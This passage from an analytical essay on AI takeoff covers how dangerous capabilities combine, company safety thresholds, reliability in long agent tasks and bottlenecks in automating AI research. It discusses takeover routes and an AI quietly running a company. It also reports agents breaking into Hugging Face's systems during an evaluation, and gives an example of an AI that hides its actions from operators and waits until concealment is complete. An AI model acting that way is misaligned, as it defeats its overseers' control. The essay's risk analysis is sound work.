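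Scores on ordinary benchmarks correlate strongly across AI models, which suggests that the capabilities crucial for decisive power would tend to rise together too. If so, an AI is more likely to have all of them than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. But nobody has measured these correlations near the levels where the capabilities become dangerous.

The sets also affect which safeguards help most. Removing D from the independent example leaves a risk of 12.5%, and removing B leaves 25%, but removing A reduces it to zero. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four routes by which AI might gain a decisive advantage:

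- Somebody finds an algorithm for general intelligence when there is already plenty of cheap hardware to run it on.
- Machines design faster machines.
- AI designs more intelligent AI.
- People gradually hand over more and more of society's work to AI.

Sotala concludes that controlling AI means dealing with all of the routes, since blocking one leaves the others open. This is true if the routes are separate, but if they share a step, as both sets in the example share A, blocking that step blocks them all. The risks of routes that share a step also can't be added up as if they were independent.

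Gradual handover is a difficult case for the claim that a few capabilities are enough. It may only require AI that does a great many ordinary jobs well and cheaply, without superhuman skill at any of them. That could take nearly as many capabilities as general intelligence.

### Resources, access and defences

Sotala points out that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. Even the most brilliant strategist could not do so from a prison cell. No list of capabilities is therefore sufficient for decisive power, because what an agent can do also depends on what it controls.

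Turchin similarly argues that an AI's power also depends on data, money and the weapons it already controls. A system connected to a state's sensors doesn't have to infer what it can observe. It also has no reason to escape its creators if they keep giving it better hardware. In the independent example, if the AI also needed an outside resource that it had an even chance of getting, the risk would fall from 31% to about 16%. If its owner provided the resource, the risk would return to 31% with no change in the AI.

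Lists of mental abilities also leave out the need for physical action. After a machine or a drug is designed, somebody has to build and test it, and AI is much weaker at handling objects than at writing. This weakness slows any plan that depends on laboratories or factories, but it matters less for attacking computers or persuading people to do the physical work.

People could supply many of the other things an AI lacked. Bostrom's strategist gets human researchers to improve it, and Turchin's weapons designer relies on somebody to ask the questions and act on the answers. Sotala adds that companies might voluntarily give an AI freedom and resources, because doing so was profitable or because they trusted the AI. An AI that officially only advised a company could run it in practice if its advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

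In the independent example, human help would raise the chance of having a sufficient set from 31% to 50% if people reliably supplied D, or to 62.5% if they supplied A instead. But helpers can also refuse, make mistakes or tell the authorities, and a plan that needs hundreds of them is hard to keep secret. Human help is therefore a better substitute for a missing skill when the plan needs only a few people than when it needs a whole society to cooperate.

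Better defences also raise the level of capability an AI needs. Sotala notes that how good an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. Similarly, hacking skill that would have been devastating against one year's software might do little against software that defenders have since repaired with equally good AI.

Equal tools don't guarantee equal results, however. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws, an attacker needs only one, and defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw in time. If the repairs are independent, at least one flaw remains with probability

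1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If defenders fix each flaw with 99% probability, the figure falls to about 10%. Defenders may therefore need to be much more thorough than attackers. Turchin argues that causing a catastrophe takes less intelligence as technology improves, because more of the difficult work has already been done.

The harm AI systems can do depends on their access and safeguards as well as their abilities, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at its top level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, according to later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

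### The thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies already treat a few capabilities separately in their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December.

| Area | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training |
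| New chemical and biological weapons | The ability to replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on the AI, extensive access to sensitive assets, and moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive |
| Automated research in key fields | The ability to do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers |

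None of these thresholds requires an AI that matches people at everything. The weapons thresholds apply to people and AI working together. For new weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, so the model has to supply only what such a team lacks. The threshold for misaligned AI depends on access as well as skill, so a company could cross it by trusting an existing model with more of its work.

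Automated research is on the list partly because it could make all the other threats develop quickly, which is close to Bostrom's argument about intelligence amplification. For AI research, it is enough either that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' growth in one, so a measure of progress that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold.

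Anthropic says that a developer that crosses a threshold should make a strong argument that its safeguards prevent catastrophic harm, but crossing one doesn't automatically stop development. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it separates from its own plans. It doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if its competitors don't.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses levels instead. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company started rewriting the framework in August 2026.

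For cybersecurity, the Critical level has two conditions, either of which is sufficient. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. It released the model on September 3. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and it planned to give defenders wider access later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

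OpenAI prepared for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Carlsmith's conditions of planning and strategic awareness matter mainly for unauthorised actions, because a malicious user can supply the planning and awareness that a model lacks. The Critical level is also far below a superpower in Bostrom's sense. It measures what a model can do to well-protected systems, while a model with a superpower would have to exceed the combined ability of everyone else, including defenders who use the same model.

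Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos 5.1 show that one model can cross some thresholds and not others. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. Yet Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. The capabilities seem to rise together but reach dangerous levels at different times.

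In November Anthropic came to the same conclusion about new weapons for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work on research problems with the model, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computation but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

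Fujimura's research agent also lacked this kind of judgement when it chose its questions. Lacking it is a real obstacle for a novice working with the model, but that obstacle is less reassuring if an expert can provide the judgement. Anthropic's test included experts, so its low feasibility scores are more informative than scores from a test of the model alone would have been.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports, agreed with the decision about weapons but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed it. He doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. He also disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research. A few days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.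 In its policy, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In September 2026, Google introduced tracked levels that give earlier warnings, below its main thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate assessments of these weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

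Separate thresholds are easier to test than a general idea of dangerous intelligence, but they can miss combinations. A model slightly below the thresholds for both manipulation and hacking might still be able to talk an employee into granting access that it could not have gained by hacking alone. Google's report partly addresses this with an overall assessment of the risk of losing control, and Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together.

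## How the way parts combine makes progress smooth or sudden

AI companies mostly test dangerous capabilities one at a time, but catastrophes and useful work usually require several capabilities together. How suddenly a system improves depends partly on how the performance of its parts combines. If a job requires many parts to work at once, steady progress on each part can turn a nearly useless system into a reliable one within a few years, without any special mechanism.

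### Adding, multiplying and taking the weakest

Suppose a job has twenty parts, and success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The overall result could follow any of three rules:

- **Adding:** each part earns its own share of the credit, so the overall score is the average. An exam with twenty questions works this way.
- **Multiplying:** the job succeeds only if every part does, so the chances multiply. In a twenty-step calculation, for example, one wrong step spoils the answer.
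- **Taking the weakest:** the worst part sets the result, as the slowest machine sets the pace of an assembly line.

| Reliability of each part | Average | Weakest part | Chance that all twenty succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 82% |

When each part improves from 80% to 95%, the exam score also rises by 15 points, but the chance of getting the whole calculation right rises from about 1% to 36%. If each part then improves to 99%, that chance rises to 82%. Someone who tested only the whole calculation would see a long run of failures followed by rapid success, and might conclude that developers had discovered something new. By testing the parts when they were at 90%, they could have worked out in advance the chance of getting the whole calculation right at 95% and 99%.

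The average and the weakest part give the same score here because all the parts are equally good, but the two scores differ when one part lags. With nineteen parts at 99% and one at 20%, the average is 95%, the weakest part is at 20%, and the chance that all twenty succeed is 17%. Bringing the last part up to 99% adds only four points to the average but raises the chance that all twenty succeed to 82%. This improvement would look like a breakthrough even if it took only routine engineering.

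Progress can rise steeply without a discontinuity. If every part starts with a 20% failure rate and the rate halves each year, the chance that all twenty succeed goes from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78% in successive years. The rise is fast, but no single year accounts for most of it. Quadrupling the number of parts to 80 delays the rise by about two years and makes it no steeper. A discontinuity requires something more, such as one essential part that suddenly starts to work after all the others are ready.

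### Skills that appear suddenly in training

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied the multiplying rule in a small image generator. They trained it to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, but showed it only four of the eight combinations, which did not include a small blue triangle. By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it kept using red, the more common colour, until the tenth. It did not draw a small blue triangle until around the fortieth pass.

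The scoring method affected how sudden progress looked. The ability seemed to appear abruptly when Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right, but progress looked smooth when they added the three results instead. With only three parts, though, how late the model learned colour probably affected the suddenness more than the number of parts did.

They also worked out what would happen with more abilities. Suppose each of n abilities has a chance p of appearing in each step of training, and the model never loses one. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

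P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If a model needs 20 abilities and has a 10% chance of learning each missing one at each step, then after ten steps it has on average 65% of them but only a 0.02% chance of having them all. After 20 steps these figures are 88% and 7%, and after 30 steps, 96% and 42%. The calculation assumes the abilities are independent, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models.

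Researchers saw similar jumps in large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a larger model gets each digit right 90% of the time instead of 60%. The share of correct digits rises smoothly with the model's size, but the share of completely correct answers goes from 8% to 59% because all five digits must be right.

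This helps explain the jumps, but they are still real. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the customer. The digit score is more useful to a forecaster because it changes earlier. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all. In some experiments, for example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it.

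Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, described the reverse case, in which sudden gains in the parts add up to a smooth total. They suggested that networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those most often useful. To show how this could work, they trained small networks on 500 odd-or-even puzzles like those in Michaud's later work on narrow AI, with some puzzles appearing far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the overall error fell smoothly because it averaged hundreds of separate drops.

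In real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, Michaud and colleagues found a few words that became predictable at one particular size. Predictions of most words improved at several sizes, as expected if each prediction drew on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that their model can accurately predict how performance improves with a network's size, but usually underestimates the improvement from longer training. The chunks are therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation of smooth progress. Still, the toy example shows that a smooth benchmark average doesn't rule out sudden changes in particular skills, including dangerous ones.

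### Whether long tasks follow the multiplying rule

A long task gives an AI agent many chances to fail, so its chances of success at each step may multiply. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best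 model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task continues. Hamilton's curve has an extra number, k. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

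success = 0.5^((t/T)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the half-life rule. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life rule predicts, and worse on short ones. Newer measurements fit this pattern better than they fit a constant failure rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, from METR's data, that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours, while a k of 0.6 would put it a little under two hours. Estimates at 99%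 reliability remain very uncertain, because Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well but give estimates at that level that differ by a factor of 20.

A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes, or that an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour usually understands the task. But it could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, since the runs still going after an hour would mostly be on easy ones. Task length is also not always a good measure of the number of parts. The main analysis in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left out benchmarks on which task length poorly predicted whether models would succeed.

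*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether success rates multiply. It gave 19 models small jobs on simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login to fetch a reading, and chains of up to 20 of these jobs. The models passed 93% of the single jobs. Multiplying their success rates on the single jobs predicted that they would pass 41% of the 20-job chains, but they passed 74%. This comparison leaves out two groups of chains that contain most of the chains no model ever passed.

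Part of the gap came from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. The other likely reason is that a model that handles the early jobs on a service tends to handle the later ones too, so failures cluster on the same services. In the extreme case, where a model understands a service either completely or not at all, a 95% success rate on each job means a 95% success rate on the chain, however long it is.

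In other cases, the whole does worse than its parts. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 59% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 37% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Those changes had made the later work harder: of 663 failures later in a series, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

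Peng and colleagues propose measuring the mismatch with a "horizon residual", the natural logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual success:

residual = ln(predicted / actual)

If an agent makes each of four repairs with 80% reliability, multiplying those rates predicts that it will make all four 41% of the time. If the actual rate is 10%, the residual is 1.41. For the 20-job chains, the residual is about −0.59, which is negative because the models did better than predicted. A developer who measured the residual on existing tasks could use it to correct forecasts for slightly harder ones, though it wouldn't show why the predictions were off.

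Another recent review, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), treats multiplication as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. It finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. *SkillHorizon* (2026) describes a less dramatic failure, in which agents increasingly stopped with much of the work undone and much of their tool-use allowance unspent as the tasks grew. Testing each step separately would miss this problem, because the skill the agents lack is continuing to work through a long task.

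Recovery from errors may matter most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair, and concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on how often an agent detects an error and recovers. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it caught and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 60%, and if it fixed nine in ten, to 90%. To reach 90% without recovery, it would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time. Better error checking alone could therefore look like a large improvement across all of the agent's capabilities.

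### A large final discovery or a small last part

That kind of improvement differs from the simple core that Byrnes expects somebody to discover. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough, from a "missing gear", a small last part that makes the others work. Either could cause a jump, but a team might come across a missing gear by adjusting an existing design, whereas finding a secret sauce takes a deep new idea.

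A steam locomotive missing one crucial valve moves only as fast as its crew can push it, perhaps one kilometre an hour. With the valve fitted, it can reach a hundred, although all the power comes from the fire and boiler that were already there. Its speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of parts installed, so a locomotive with 95% of its parts doesn't travel at 95 kilometres an hour.

Yet steam engines developed gradually. Early engines by Thomas Savery and Thomas Newcomen pumped water and wasted most of their fuel, and about a century passed between Savery's pump and the first working locomotives. Removing a part from a finished machine is a poor guide to what earlier machines could do without it, because their designers arranged the parts they had to do something useful. AI developers do the same when they let a model with poor memory save notes and read them later.

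This is close to the argument in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that people usually learn to build a slightly worse version of something before the real thing. If so, an incredibly intelligent AI would come after a slightly worse one that was already transforming the economy almost as fast. In an online debate with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be predecessors but denied that they would have nearly the same effect. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

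The two sides seem to imagine different kinds of "slightly worse" systems. If all twenty parts work 97.5% of the time instead of 99%, the system succeeds 60% of the time instead of 82%, so it is still a useful predecessor. If nineteen parts work 99% of the time and the twentieth is absent, the system never succeeds. Christiano's argument is therefore strong when developers can build a poor version of every part, and Yudkowsky's is strong when an essential part either works or doesn't. Most known gaps in current AI look like weak parts rather than missing ones. Agents already check their work, plan and remember, but not well enough. Christiano added that developers can measure how well AI does AI research without human help, so they should see it improve before it takes over the work.

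Differences in human ability also provide evidence for a small last part. Wei Dai, whom the same wiki page quotes, argued that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same design as an ordinary professor's, so a few small changes might make an AI far better. But the gap between von Neumann and the professor could arise without any missing part, because the reliabilities of mental steps multiply. If some shared resource raised the reliability of each of twenty steps from 95% to 98%, the chance of completing a difficult piece of reasoning that needs them all would rise from 36% to 67%. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that a biological lineage can't be missing an essential part, because every ancestor had to work.

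Rohin Shah has described how progress could jump without a new discovery or a final part falling into place. He thinks a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn a great many tasks, and that almost every task needs these factors at a nearly human level. Suppose there is one such factor, and it rises by two points a year. If every task needs a level between 95 and 105, an AI will master none of them for decades and then all of them within five years. The number of tasks at which AI beats people would jump, even though anyone who could measure the factor itself would see steady growth. Shah dislikes using the number of tasks as a measure because it shows so little until AI is nearly at human level.

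The result in this example depends heavily on the range of levels the tasks need. If they needed levels from 80 to 120, mastering them all would take 20 years. AI Impacts makes a related point about competition with people, whose abilities vary so much that "human level" is probably a wide range of ability rather than a single level.

### Three arguments for a sudden arrival

AI Impacts examined whether AGI is more likely than other technologies to arrive with a discontinuity. Its starting point was that large discontinuities are rare. Its researchers had verified about five advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and knew of several other likely cases. They excluded measures that start from zero, because even a new brand's first scooter would count as an infinite jump over the brand's past record. They were not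 convinced by any of the arguments for expecting a discontinuity near AGI, but they consider the question open.

If intelligence comes from one simple, valuable algorithm, researchers might find it in one or a few steps, each of which would bring huge progress. Supporters of this view say that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and that the mental operations needed for the board game Go might be enough for a large class of other problems. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused sudden jumps in progress. If deep learning is already that algorithm, further progress depends mostly on hardware, which usually improves gradually.

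This argument loses its force if dozens of discoveries are missing, but the reply doesn't depend on that number, since it grants that intelligence may be simple. The reply's strength depends on the comparison with other simple inventions, and AI Impacts said it would reconsider if such inventions often turned out to cause discontinuities.

**Uneven skills.** To replace a person, a machine needs a minimum level of every skill in the job. By the time it has the last one, it may be far better than people at the others. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for all roads might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would suddenly improve when such cars became common.

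More parts make this argument stronger. In the earlier example with a 10% chance per step, a typical ability arrives by about step 7, but a full set of twenty doesn't have an even chance of being complete until around step 32. Abilities that arrive by step 7 would have about 25 more steps to improve.

AI Impacts answered that machines rarely have to replace people all at once, because people can fill in for the missing parts. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive. In the example with nineteen parts at 99% and one at 20%, having a person do the weak part with 95% reliability raises overall success from 17% to 78%. When the machine later masters that part, success rises only to 82%, so most of the jump has already happened. Early AI research systems worked this way, with people choosing the problem or picking the best results.

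This reply works best when few parts are missing. If ten of the twenty are missing, people have to do half of the job, and every handover between person and machine is another chance to fail. People also can't always use a machine's strengths. A computer that reacts in a millisecond but can't steer safely is of little use to a human driver, because the driver can't steer at that speed. An AI acting against its operators' wishes might not be able to ask for help. People also slow down the parts they take over, which limits the speed of progress even where they make it smoother.

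**Payoff thresholds.** Steady technical progress can have a sudden effect when something important becomes possible only above a certain level. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. Similarly, an AI might be useless for AI research at one level of capability and helpful at a slightly higher one, because it can then automate a particular step.

AI Impacts replied that people will pay to reach a valuable threshold early. If a gun were a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one that did. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped without a clear jump in cost-effectiveness.

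This reply depends on whether people know where the threshold is and want to cross it, and has little to do with the number of parts. Both conditions are doubtful for the most dangerous thresholds. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. No customer is paying for better concealment, so the market wouldn't smooth out that change, and the AI's good behaviour just below the threshold would look reassuring.

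### How lumpy AI progress has been

Progress is lumpy if it comes mainly from a few large advances, and Hanson doesn't expect progress in AI to be much lumpier than in other fields. In 2018 he answered Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero by saying that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how lumpy progress is, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He compared it to an earthquake, since one large earthquake doesn't show that earthquakes have become larger.

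Hanson also suggested using citations to test whether a few huge advances drove machine learning more than other sciences. In most fields, the distribution of citations looks nearly the same once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were different, he expected a few of its papers to receive an unusually large share of the citations, but he predicted that they would not. He admitted that the test could fail if scientists cite papers according to their rank within a field. The most important paper would then get the same share whether it was slightly or enormously better than the next, and every field would look equally lumpy.

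The wiki page *Lumpiness* points out that even ordinary innovation is quite uneven, which might be enough to put one team well ahead. The page also describes how hundreds of small insights might do little until one more takes the system over a threshold. Data on the size of innovations can't rule this out, because they would show no lumps even if the system's abilities had jumped. Checking for such a jump requires measuring what AI systems can do.

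METR's time horizons are one such measure. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Progress then seems to have sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to reinforcement learning, whose effect it expected to fade in 2026 or 2027. At these rates, a year of recent progress equals about 25 months at the old pace. That is a large speedup, but AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity was ten years of progress in one advance.

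Individual releases also fall well short of that mark. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the horizon of Anthropic's best model went from about 4.9 hours to about 12, a gain equal to about eight months of progress on METR's long-run trend. These horizons are quite uncertain because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. But even if the newer model's horizon were about 61 hours, the top of its 95% interval, the gain would equal only about two years of progress on that trend. These figures come from a METR page last updated in May 2026, so they leave out models released since then.

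## How unfinished parts limit the speed of AI progress

Progress can be continuous and still very fast. If an ability doubles every three months through small, regular improvements, it grows 16-fold in a year, although no week adds more than 6%. At one doubling every 14 months, the same growth takes more than four and a half years. AI models have improved at both rates on Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design. The models' efficiency relative to the best human experts doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

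The speed of takeoff depends partly on the AI research tasks that AI still does badly or not at all, because these slow down the rest of the research.

### One self-improving system or many tools

Yudkowsky's "brain in a box" would become superhuman by improving itself. Drexler, who expected AI to develop as a collection of services, thought rapid improvement didn't require such an agent. Developers can automate the many tasks of AI research with separate tools, which might clean training data, find bugs, or suggest network designs. Each tool speeds up research, including the research that produces the next tool, so the technology as a whole improves itself even though no single tool does.

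Suppose a project has five stages of 20 days each, and a new tool halves the time for one of them. The project shrinks from 100 days to 90, which makes it 1.11 times as fast. Four more such tools, one for each remaining stage, bring it down to 50 days. The last tool also saves ten days, but it makes the project 1.2 times as fast because the earlier tools have already cut the total to 60 days.

Drexler also argued that people could guide and monitor this process from outside the central loop of research, so their oversight need not slow it down. This is plausible as long as checking the results takes less time than producing them.

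One general model now fills many of these roles, so a better model speeds up many parts of research at once. But the speed of progress depends more on how much of the work AI systems cover than on how many systems are involved.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

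overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The denominator is the new time as a share of the old. The unchanged work still takes 1 − f, and the faster work takes f/s. If AI makes 90% of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast overall.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
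| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the whole can get at most 10 times as fast, and if it does 99% instantly, at most 100 times. Covering more of the work can help as much as doing it much faster. AI that does 99% of the work ten times as fast speeds up the whole as much as AI that does 90% of it a hundred times as fast.

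The last few capabilities can therefore matter most. If a project has ten equally long stages that become instant one at a time, the first to do so makes the project 1.11 times as fast. The ninth doubles its speed, from 5 times the original to 10, and the tenth removes the limit. Even if automation proceeded steadily, at one stage per year, research would seem to speed up slowly for most of a decade and then very quickly.

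Here the job always succeeds, and the unfinished parts determine how long it takes. This effect is different from that of multiplied reliabilities, which determine whether a job succeeds at all.

### When the remaining work can change

The formula assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same. Researchers can often avoid some of it, for example by predicting the result of an experiment instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. The best models closed about half of the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

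Good decisions can also shorten a bottleneck that faster work can't. Suppose that researchers' work takes 60 days of a 100-day project and waiting for experiments takes the other 40. If the researchers' work became instant, the project would still take 40 days, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. But if better-designed experiments also reached the same result with half the computing, the wait would fall to 20 days and the project would be five times as fast.

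AI may work faster than people even where it is no better than them. If it matched people on the last 1% of the work but did it 30 times as fast, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 100 times to 3,000 times. But the remaining work can also grow. For example, a team that produces eight times as much code may have eight times as much to review.

Forecasters disagree about how much these adjustments matter in AI laboratories, where progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power. In July, METR (2026) considered what would happen if Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code. Their research output would probably grow less than eightfold, since code is only part of the job and some of the extra code may have little value. METR guessed that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This matches the bottleneck formula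 if researchers' work makes up 70% of the total.

Anthropic was more pessimistic, estimating that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In the formula, this means researchers' work would make up only 51% of the total, so even infinitely fast researchers could barely double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that researchers who worked 40 times as fast would much more than double it.

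*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, gives one reason to agree with Redwood. It describes an imaginary laboratory with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. If that laboratory would make much less progress, then one with a huge number of fast automated researchers should make much more progress than today's. The argument assumes that the effect is similar in both directions, which may be wrong. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve fewer meals if it had only one, but it may not serve many more with a thousand cooks in the same kitchen.

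### An economy with weak links

Economists ask the same question about whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that production requires many tasks, that either people or machines can do each one, and that firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that doing one extremely well makes up only slightly for doing another badly.

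A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in a bicycle factory. At 1 or above, infinite productivity in a single task would be enough for infinite output. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

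(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s), the limit in the bottleneck formula with a share of spending in place of a share of time. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also considered infinite productivity in all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they took to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by 238% if it is 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated from past technologies.

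Jones and Tonetti's history of the US economy suggests that automating new tasks matters more for productivity growth than improving the machines that do already automated tasks. They calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

Their model of the future includes a feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They ran it with two rates of improvement:

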